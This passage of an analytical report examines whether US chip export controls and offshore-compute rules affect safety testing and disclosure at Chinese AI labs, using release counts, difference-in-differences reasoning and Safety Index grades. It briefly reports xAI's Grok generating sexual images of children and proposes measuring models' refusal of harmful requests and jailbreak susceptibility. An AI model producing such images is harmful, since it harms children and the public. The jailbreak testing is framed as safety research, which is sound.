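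The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rule removed the connection speed limit as a condition, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip, and those sales ended. Labs could still use the chips already in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, fourteen months after the United States restricted those chips.

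Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but faster memory. That made it poor for training models but good for running finished ones, and safety testing and customer monitoring mostly involve running finished models. The halt to H20 sales in April 2025 should therefore have hurt testing more than the October 2023 rule did. But Chinese companies had bought large stocks of H20s by then, so any effect on testing was probably delayed.

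The H200 had the longest delay between permission and delivery. President Trump allowed sales only to "approved customers" and with a 25 per cent surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The next month Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter the country. One person who knew of the instruction called it "basically a ban for now", according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* (2026). Nvidia had expected orders for more than a million H200s. By February Beijing had given ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026).

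In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so that stockpile would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left them out of its sales forecast.

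A researcher who treated January 2026 as the date Chinese labs gained chips would probably find no improvement in their testing. That would not show that chips don't matter, because very few had arrived.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling makes the before and after periods even harder to separate. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents could be higher. Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000, but its range includes 1.1 million.

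Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from customs records. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia is counted only in China's figure. The gap is therefore evidence that servers reach China indirectly, but ordinary servers also take these routes. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the indirectly shipped servers held AI chips. They value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it may have been legal, since Washington licensed some chip sales that year.

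*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays reporting by The Information, dates the American crackdown on smuggling to about a year before the November 2026 rule. As smuggling became harder, renting chips abroad became the more popular route, and the vast majority of Moonshot's Nvidia chips came from foreign data centres. A researcher who tracked only smuggled chips would see a sharp fall in supply even if a lab had mostly just changed suppliers.

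Comparing safety practice before and after a chip rule took effect measures the rule's effect given whatever the labs did to get round it. That is the right measure for judging the policy. It is weak evidence of what a severe chip shortage would do to safety work, because most of the earlier rules didn't cause one on the date they took effect.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose researchers choose a date anyway, such as the halt to H20 sales in April 2025. They can't simply compare Chinese labs before and after it, because the whole industry was changing. Difference-in-differences is a method that economists use for this problem. It subtracts the change in a group that the rule didn't affect:

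effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

SemiAnalysis counted Chinese safety results as a total for 2021 to September 2026, not as yearly rates, so the figures below are invented. Each is the share of a group's major releases that came with published safety results.

| | Year to April 2024 | Year to April 2025 | Year to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | 8% | 10% | 14% |
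| American labs | 25% | 40% | 60% |

Chinese labs published more after the halt than before it, so a simple comparison suggests that the halt did no harm. The formula gives a different answer:

(14 − 10) − (60 − 40) = −16

On this reckoning the halt lowered Chinese disclosure by 16 percentage points.

The method assumes that, without the halt, the Chinese rate would have risen from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, the same number of points as the American rate rose. This assumption is called parallel trends. The 30 per cent is the estimate of the counterfactual, *P*₀ in the opening section.

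Researchers can't observe whether the assumption is true, but they can check whether the two groups moved together earlier. In the invented table they didn't. The same formula gives (10 − 8) − (40 − 25) = −13 for the previous year, when H20 sales were still legal. If the gap would have kept widening at that rate without the halt, the halt accounts for only 3 of the 16 points.

The answer also depends on whether we assume that, without the halt, the two rates would have risen by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. The American rate rose by half, from 40 to 60 per cent. If the Chinese rate had also risen by half, it would have reached 15 per cent, which would mean the halt lowered it by only one point. The choice matters this much because the two groups started at such different rates.

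The rule must also not affect the comparison group, but chip rules affect it somewhat, because chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent become available to others. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times, and Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. If American labs used the cheaper chips to run more tests, the formula would show damage to Chinese safety practice even if Chinese labs had changed nothing.

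### No baseline, scores near zero and new laws

There is almost no data on Chinese labs' safety practice from before the October 2022 rule, because three of the nine main developers (Moonshot, DeepSeek and StepFun) did not yet exist and the others had released few language models that anyone could score for safety.

Safety frameworks are a clear example of the problem. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, so every lab's score before the controls is zero. If 80% of the comparison labs have since published one and no Chinese lab has, the formula gives (0 − 0) − (80 − 0) = −80. It would give the same answer if the chip controls had never existed and Chinese labs had simply not taken up the idea.

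Disclosure is also already so rare that it can't fall much further. SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for only 3.6 per cent of Chinese releases. The nine developers released about 150 models a year in SemiAnalysis's count, so if a chip shortage halved a disclosure rate of 2 per cent, the number with safety results would fall from three to one or two. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. A researcher would need about 2,300 releases in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, but the nine developers released only 857 in almost six years.

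Researchers could avoid the floor by testing the models themselves instead of counting reports. Weights published in 2023 still run today, so a researcher could put the same harmful requests to every open Chinese model released since then. If chip shortages weaken safeguards, models trained after a lab lost supply should refuse fewer of these requests than their predecessors or be easier to jailbreak. The scores would leave out closed models and wouldn't measure how much testing a lab did, but they would cover every year on the same scale, and most would be well above zero.

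New laws also distort the comparison by affecting disclosure at American companies. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Both took effect in the year after the H20 halt. In the invented table, if these laws caused 12 of the 20 points by which American disclosure rose, the estimated effect of the halt shrinks from −16 to (14 − 10) − (20 − 12) = −4. The European duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so they may have raised Chinese disclosure slightly. Chinese rules also changed, including the labelling duty that began in September 2025.

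Leaving American labs out doesn't solve this, because any other comparison group has its own laws and history. A researcher could instead look for a chip rule that took effect suddenly, cut supply by a lot and came after Chinese labs had a record of safety practice to compare.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule on offshore compute fits that description best. By November 2026 the Chinese labs had years of dated releases, and a few had published safety results. BIS announced the rule on 15 November and it took effect on the 19th, leaving little time to stockpile, although some companies had already rushed to rent capacity in anticipation. The rule also closed a legal channel that some labs relied on far more than others did.

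The new rule makes evasion harder than earlier rules did. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so an operator can't split a large Chinese customer among several buildings. If an operator buys chips for other clients and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, that change also needs a licence. The grace period for existing sites ends about 17 February 2027.

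Chinese labs still have some ways around the chip controls. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Parekh also lists leases through proxies as an option.

Moonshot seems to be the most exposed of the start-ups. It has already scrapped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the time between Moonshot's releases could double from six months to a year or more if it lost all its offshore compute, which may not happen.

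Moonshot's release dates are clearer evidence of what would have happened without the rule than anything available on disclosure. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model would arrive around January 2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027 if the interval doubled. If K4 appears in July 2027, the six-month delay will be a reasonable first estimate of how much Moonshot's schedule was affected by the rule and everything else that changed in autumn 2026.

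Zhipu's delay is weaker evidence for the effect of chips. After missing its November target for GLM-5.5, the company hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was still in training. At most, it explains any delay beyond the new year.

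Both companies were already turning customers away before the rule, so the rule worsened an existing shortage. Comparing safety practice before and after November can therefore show only the effect of the additional shortage.

The rule also leaves enough offshore compute for safety testing. KIberblick equates the threshold with about 750 H100s, and in the last section's example, a full set of long agent tests needed no more than about 360 for a week. A Chinese lab could still rent that many in a single foreign data centre without the operator needing a licence, provided that the site's other Chinese customers hadn't used up the allowance. Those chips couldn't train a leading model, so their best uses are testing, small experiments and serving customers. If Moonshot's tests disappear in 2027, it will be because the company preferred other uses for its remaining chips or lacked people, not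 because it had no chips to run them on.

### The distillation crackdown

The offshore rule arrived just after Anthropic and OpenAI had cut off another resource by policing distillation far more aggressively, which they began doing in September 2026. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models. The safeguards also contributed to GLM-5.5's delay.

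Reports on the labs' prospects tend to merge the two causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls and the distillation crackdown together in a headline about a possible gap of up to nine months. But according to Parekh, the nine-month figure came from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October, before the offshore rule existed. The researchers estimated that the gap with the best American models could widen to nine months, from about three to six, if distillation became impossible. Their estimate therefore does not measure the effect of the offshore rule.

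Distillation could affect safety practice by several routes:

- A lab that can't copy a stronger model's answers has to generate training data with its own models, which takes chips. Compute scarcity could then worsen without any change in export controls.
- A lab that falls further behind feels more pressure to release quickly.
- A model trained on American answers may copy some of the American model's refusals. Without them it might do worse on outside safety tests, even if the lab worked just as hard on safety as before.

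The timing helps a little to separate the effects of the crackdown and the rule. Labs that finished models between September and mid-November faced the crackdown but not the rule. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in that window, on 23 October, and still measured and reduced its hacking ability. But the rule was never in force without the crackdown, so we can't tell from the dates what the rule would have done alone.

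The chip rule and the crackdown on distillation may reinforce each other, in which case the rule's effect depends on whether the crackdown is also in place. Distillation saves computing power, so losing chips should hurt a lab less while it can still distil. Suppose the rule alone would delay a model by two months, the crackdown alone by one, and both together by six. A before-and-after comparison that allows for the crackdown would attribute five months to the rule, since the crackdown alone explains only one. Without the crackdown, the same rule would have caused a delay of two months. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, and people who argue about export controls seldom say which they mean.

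Nvidia halted licensed H200 sales two days before the rule, so comparing practice before and after the rule can't separate the effects of the two changes either. The halt probably mattered less in the short run, because Beijing was already keeping most of the chips out.

### What releases in 2027 could reveal

The explanations for weak safety practice make different predictions about the first models that Chinese labs train under the new rule. Models released before mid-February 2027 are poor tests of these predictions because labs may have trained them mostly on chips they are about to lose.

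| Explanation | What to expect in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute for testing | Moonshot shortens or drops long agent tests but keeps cheap ones | Moonshot tests Kimi K4 at least as thoroughly as K3.1 Pro |
| Engineers busy with domestic chips | Labs that switch to Huawei's chips do less of every kind of safety work, then recover | Labs that don't switch cut back just as much |
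| Pressure of being behind | Labs leave less time between finishing a model and releasing it | The time stays the same or grows as the gap widens |
| Open-weight business model | Testing changes at labs that start or stop publishing weights | Labs that close their models go on testing as before |
| Weak legal duties | Little changes until a new law, and then every lab tests more | Testing follows chip supply while the rules stay the same |
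| Culture or too few specialists | Testing changes with leaders and hiring | Testing follows chip supply while the staff stay the same |

The offshore rule could leave the labs short of staff as well as chips. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many of his colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether, according to Parekh.

Whether longer intervals between releases bring more testing depends on what lengthens them. If Moonshot takes twelve months because it trains more slowly on fewer chips, most of the additional time goes into training, and testers may have no more time to examine the finished model than before. The extra months would still help with work that doesn't need the finished model, such as designing new tests, finding biologists to review answers or checking early versions.

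Researchers would also have to decide whether to count safety tests per model or per month. For example, a team that runs two tests a month would run 12 on a model that takes six months. If the next model takes a year and gets 16 tests, its safety report will look better, but the team's monthly output will have fallen by a third. Counting per model would lead researchers to conclude that chip scarcity helped, while counting per month would lead them to conclude that it did harm. The number of tests per model matters more to users, because those tests protect them from the model they are using. The monthly figure is better for judging whether chip scarcity reduces safety work.

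The number of days between the end of training and release would be more useful than either, but few labs publish it. A lab could publish it without revealing anything about its methods. Outside testers with early access, like the government agencies that examined Kimi K3, might also be able to say how long they had to test.

Labs may publish fewer test results in 2027 even if they test as much as before, because the rule gives them more reason to hide where they got their chips. The sample will also be very small, since Moonshot may release only one major model that year. A single new banking customer or a change of safety lead could easily affect Moonshot's safety practice more than the chip rule does. Researchers could at least write down in advance which tests they expect Moonshot to drop for K4, so that they can't fit an explanation to whatever happens.

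Chinese-made chips may reduce the effect of the restrictions over time. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) quotes experts who expect the restrictions to limit access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic production. If they are right, the effect on safety testing should be strongest in 2027 and fade as Huawei delivers more chips, unless labs have by then got used to releasing models with fewer tests.

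Beijing could create the opposite test by allowing the H200s in Hong Kong into mainland China. Chinese labs would then gain up to 600,000 powerful chips while the American rule on offshore compute stayed in force. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would probably receive most of them. If a lack of compute is holding back their safety work, their next few models should come with more long agent tests and better monitoring than the last few. If the chips all go to training and customers, they will have shown that they put other things ahead of safety.

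## Comparing Chinese labs with more and less computing power

Big platforms such as Alibaba and ByteDance already have more compute than start-ups such as Moonshot and StepFun, so researchers can look for the effect of compute without waiting for another change in chip supply. If scarce chips cause weak safety practice, the platforms should do more safety work than the start-ups. SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results instead puts the start-ups ahead. But the count is a crude measure of safety work, and outsiders know little about how many chips each lab has.

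### How much compute each lab has

The labs don't publish inventories of their chips. Outsiders have to work from spending, leases and executives' remarks.

| Lab | Public evidence about its compute | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and trains mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia | How much of that capacity holds AI chips |
| Alibaba | Plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years and also trains in South-East Asia | How much goes to Qwen rather than cloud customers |
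| Tencent | Lost a lease on about 100,000 advanced chips | What replaced them |
| Baidu | Relies mainly on Nvidia but makes its own Kunlun chips | Its total |
| DeepSeek | Trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s | What it has now |
| Zhipu | Spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 | The split between Nvidia and Huawei chips |
| MiniMax | Spent $142 million on R&D compute in nine months of 2025 | Its spending since |
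| Moonshot | Rents the vast majority of its Nvidia chips abroad | How many |
| StepFun | Planned a $500 million share listing | Almost everything |

The figure for ByteDance, a fifth of China's data-center capacity, comes from ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026), which adds that the company leases most of its share. Everlyn and colleagues put the national total at more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's share would be about 4.8 gigawatts. That could power some 3.4 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese companies, so much of it must run ordinary servers for ByteDance's apps. Published estimates of China's total capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

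Spending is a better guide to the start-ups' computing power. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, Zhipu's $183 million would have paid for 14,000 to 21,000 chips running continuously for six months. MiniMax's $142 million would have paid for 7,000 to 11,000 for nine months. Several big internet companies each bought about 10,000 H200s under licence, which is about as many chips as MiniMax used for all its research in 2025.

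Offshore rental is the largest gap in the data. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be remotely using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 1.05 million is near the bottom of that range. Cloud providers that track the figure don't publish it, and neither estimate divides the total among labs. The trade records that Nanos and colleagues used to study smuggling don't help, because they leave out chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers from there.

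Estimates of domestic supply also differ. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If a B300 counts as about two and a half H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. The difference matters less for labs that rely mainly on Nvidia, as Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still do, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

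So the platforms almost certainly have more chips than the start-ups, but nobody can rank the companies reliably within either group.

### More chips, more money, more customers

The labs with more chips also have more money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have changed his mind about which matters more. In 2024 he said money had never been the difficulty, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

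Both statements could be true, since leading models have become much more expensive to train, and a start-up with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips would still have to pay for them. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), still only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

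A lab with more chips isn't necessarily less short of them either, because a platform like ByteDance also has far more users to serve. Suppose a platform has 300,000 chips and uses 90 per cent of them for customers, while a start-up has 20,000 and uses 20 per cent for customers. The platform has fifteen times as many chips but only 30,000 left for research and testing, against the start-up's 16,000. Real start-ups also spent a small share of their compute budgets on serving customers in 2025, about 5 per cent at Zhipu and 21 per cent at MiniMax. The platforms' share isn't public, so a comparison of platforms with start-ups may not be a comparison of labs that have plenty of chips with labs that are short of them.

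### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis counted a release as having a safety result if it found a published evaluation that it could match to that specific model. China Economic Review reports that 31 of the 857 releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 met that standard, nine of them at or before launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure, and the remaining 13 apparently came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

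| Developer | Releases | With a safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| All four platforms | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups published results for their models about three times as often as the platforms did. A standard way to check whether such a gap could be chance is to divide it by its standard error, the amount by which gaps of this kind typically vary by luck:

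z = (6.3% − 2.0%) ÷ 1.32% ≈ 3.2

If releases were independent and both groups had the same underlying disclosure rate, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur by chance about once in 800 tries. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the companies with fewer chips disclose more.

### Nine companies, not 857 releases

But releases aren't independent draws. Whether a model comes with a safety result depends largely on its developer's habits, and a company that never publishes results will leave them out of its hundredth model as it did out of its first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

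effective sample = releases ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of releases per company, about 95, and ρ measures how alike one company's releases are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than releases from different companies, and 1 if they are all the same. Even a small ρ matters a great deal when *m* is large:

| ρ | Effective sample | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 857 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 297 | 1.9 |
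| 0.05 | 150 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 82 | 1.0 |

A ρ of 0.02 is enough to bring z below 1.96, the minimum researchers usually want, and the true ρ is probably higher.

Another approach treats each company as one observation. There are 126 ways to split nine companies into a group of four and a group of five. Even if every start-up had a higher disclosure rate than every platform, a split that lopsided in either direction would happen by chance 2 times in 126, or 1 in 63. That is the strongest result this test can give with nine companies, and it is far weaker than 1 in 800. A single start-up with no published results would weaken it further.

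One start-up could also account for most of the gap between start-ups and platforms. Suppose it had 12 of the 20 results and 80 of the 317 releases. The other four start-ups would then have 8 results from 237 releases, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and the z-score for the difference between them and the platforms would be about 1.1.

Individual platforms are even harder to compare. Tencent's rate would double if it published one more result. ByteDance probably has more compute than Baidu and has a slightly lower rate, but that comparison is based on two results from one company and one from the other.

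### Every size counts as a release

Developers often release a model in several sizes, from one that runs on a phone to one that needs a rack of servers. Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes. If each size counts as a separate release, a lab that thoroughly tests only the largest of eight and publishes the results scores one out of eight, while a lab that does the same for a model with a single size scores one out of one.

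An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Releases | Flagship models | Flagships with results | Share of releases | Share of flagships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 4 | 3 | 7.5% | 75% |
| Lab B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10% | 20% |

Lab A does much better on the most important models, but it looks worse because it publishes ten versions of each. A lab can also look better than it should if one report covers a whole model family and a researcher counts it for every size.

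The platforms average 135 releases each and the start-ups 63, so counting results per release probably makes the platforms look worse than they are. Per company, the platforms average 2.75 results and the start-ups 4, so the start-ups still lead, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of three.

Three of the start-ups also didn't exist in 2021 or 2022, when few developers anywhere published safety tests, so those years count mostly against the older companies. A count that stops in mid-September misses the hacking results that Moonshot published with Kimi K3.1 Pro five weeks later.

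### Zhipu, the lab that should have done worst

Zhipu seems the hardest case to explain if the controls cause weak safety practice. The US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it any product covered by US export rules, not only advanced chips. Zhipu trains some of its models on Huawei's chips. Yet SemiAnalysis found that it was the only one of the nine developers with a published safety result for every year since 2022.

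Three of those five years came before the blacklisting, so the record allows a small before-and-after comparison. The run did not end in 2025, as it should have if losing American suppliers had squeezed out safety testing altogether.

A lab that went from publishing safety tests for every model to publishing them for only one model a year would still have a result for every year, though. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, its main model of mid-2025, apparently had no safety section, so the lab's result for that year presumably came from a different model or appeared later.

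It also isn't clear that blacklisting left Zhipu short of chips. In the six months right after it was blacklisted, Zhipu spent $183 million on R&D compute, more than MiniMax spent in nine months, so it evidently found someone to sell it computing time. The visible shortage came a year later, when customers wanted more of its coding product than it could serve. Zhipu may therefore be the most restricted of the nine developers but not the one with the least compute.

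Its use of Huawei's chips is a more plausible handicap. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That is still far more than a set of safety tests needs. DIGITIMES's *China's next AI frontier is silicon, not smarter models* (2026) describes a contest among Chinese developers to make their models run at scale on Chinese chips. A lab that can run its models on these chips for customers can also run them for safety testing.

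Zhipu also has reasons to publish that are unrelated to chips. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and the academic paper on its 2022 model, GLM-130B, reported tests for bias and toxic language, as papers on language models often did at the time. Habits from university research could explain Zhipu's early publishing record better than computing power could.

The company's safety practice in the later years may owe more to what its models can do. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying that GLM-5.3 sometimes passed a set of hacking tests that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 always failed. A company has more to test for when its model becomes much better at hacking.

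Zhipu has kept publishing safety results under heavy American restrictions, so such restrictions don't always stop a lab from doing so. But its record doesn't show how many more it would have published without them, which is the effect that matters here.

### What else differs between the companies

The platforms and the start-ups differ in many ways besides compute, and several of these could produce the gap in SemiAnalysis's count.

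Start-ups that publish a model's weights usually release a technical report too, because they want outside developers to adopt the model. Safety scores fit naturally in such a report. A platform company that sells a closed model through its own cloud has less need to write one. This difference alone could make start-ups disclose more safety results without doing more safety testing.

The labs also have different customers. The platforms' chatbots serve a huge number of people in China, while Zhipu and Moonshot also sell to programmers and companies, some of them abroad, who may ask whether a model is safe to connect to their systems. A large company might also keep test results private because a bad score for one model could hurt the reputation of its other businesses.

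Being publicly listed doesn't seem to explain much. Investors might demand more disclosure from listed companies, but Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been listed for years and publish little. Zhipu and MiniMax went public only in January 2026.

Nine companies are too few to hold all these things constant. Just six features (size, main customers, openness, share listing, university roots and overseas sales) with two possible values each give 64 combinations, and nine companies can fill at most nine of them. Size is the worst problem, because every platform is big and every start-up is small. No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of having many chips and being a very large company when the two always go together.

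### What a better comparison would need

A fairer count would include only each lab's flagship models and record what kind of test each one had. SemiAnalysis's total counts a toxicity score and a test of hacking ability equally, but if computing power is scarce, labs should be expected to drop the hacking test, which takes more of it, and keep the toxicity score. Counting only flagships would leave perhaps a few dozen models, but each would reflect a real decision about testing.

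Researchers would also need to estimate each lab's compute for each year, excluding what it uses to serve customers. Open weights can help because they reveal how many active parameters a model has, and the compute used per token of training text rises in proportion to that number. Willison lists 49 billion active parameters for Tencent's Hy4 Preview, against 21 billion for Hy3 a few months earlier, so the new model took about 2.3 times as much compute per token. The amount of training text is harder to find out, and a single training run uses only a fraction of a lab's compute.

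With yearly figures, researchers could compare each lab with itself:

safety practice = lab's usual level + industry level that year + β × log(compute) + chance

The first term controls for whatever stays the same at a company, such as Zhipu's university roots or Alibaba's size. The second controls for changes that affect every lab, such as a new law. β is then the effect of compute, estimated from years when a lab's supply changed by a different amount than its rivals' did.

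Poor compute estimates would bias β towards zero. If the labs' true compute typically varies by a factor of three, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, researchers will find only about half of the true effect. Comparing a lab with itself over time makes this worse, because compute varies less from year to year within a lab than it does between labs. If the true yearly change is typically a factor of 1.5 and the estimate of that change is typically wrong by a factor of three, they will find about 12 per cent of the effect. If a lab's estimates are wrong by the same factor every year, the error cancels out of this comparison. So it is better to use one source for each lab, even a biased one, than to switch between sources.

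Researchers could compare labs using outside tests instead of the labs' own disclosures. ChinAI reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium. The academy anonymised most of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the company with more computing power did better. If it published the names, researchers could compare Alibaba with Zhipu on the same tests.

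DeepSeek may soon provide the best comparison within one lab. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that the company is raising at least $12 billion, and perhaps as much as $15 billion, with Tencent's backing. If DeepSeek spent half of $12 billion on compute over three years, at $3 an hour for an H100, it could run about 76,000 of them continuously. That is more than three times the upper estimate for Zhipu's research in 2025. DeepSeek would still need a supplier able to provide the chips after the November rule on offshore compute.

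The money would also pay for staff, so researchers would need to track DeepSeek's hiring as well as its chips. Moonshot is a useful comparison because it is losing offshore compute at about the same time and faces the same regulators. If DeepSeek starts running long agent tests that it used to skip while Moonshot drops them, the chip shortage will look like a cause. If DeepSeek gets its chips and its next safety report is no longer than the 12 pages it wrote for R1, the shortage probably wasn't the reason the R1 report was short.

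## Comparing Chinese labs with similar labs in other countries

All nine Chinese developers face the American chip controls, so comparing them with one another reveals little about how they would behave without the controls. Labs elsewhere can be useful comparisons if they resemble the Chinese labs in other ways. Mistral, a French start-up, publishes the weights of its models and has far less compute than the leading American labs, but no export rule keeps it from buying Nvidia chips. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's American lab, both have ample compute, and Meta has a history of publishing weights. xAI is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and SpaceX runs the giant Colossus 2 data centre.

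One panel of reviewers has graded all three, along with Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

### How reviewers grade the labs

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best, using fixed standards rather than a curve. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

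| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (as Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
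| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A difference of 0.01, like the one between Zhipu and Alibaba, isn't meaningful.

### Plenty of chips and a failing grade

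xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. It did test Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry and hacking, but reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a bad test result to a decision about release. Plentiful chips are clearly not enough to produce good safety practice. Still, more chips might help a lab that already wanted to do more testing, and xAI gives little sign of having wanted to.

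xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh in about six months, and a chip shortage is an unlikely reason. It failed to answer the Institute's survey for the first time. The Institute had also added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth over the same period. It published a fuller safety framework and reported that its Muse Spark model would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. But Meta still scored only half as high as Anthropic, and a shortage of chips can't explain much of that difference.

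Meta is a weaker test of the effect of open release than its history suggests. The Index graded Muse Spark months before Meta published any of that family's weights in October 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta has kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta has both more compute and a more cautious release policy than DeepSeek, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of those differences.

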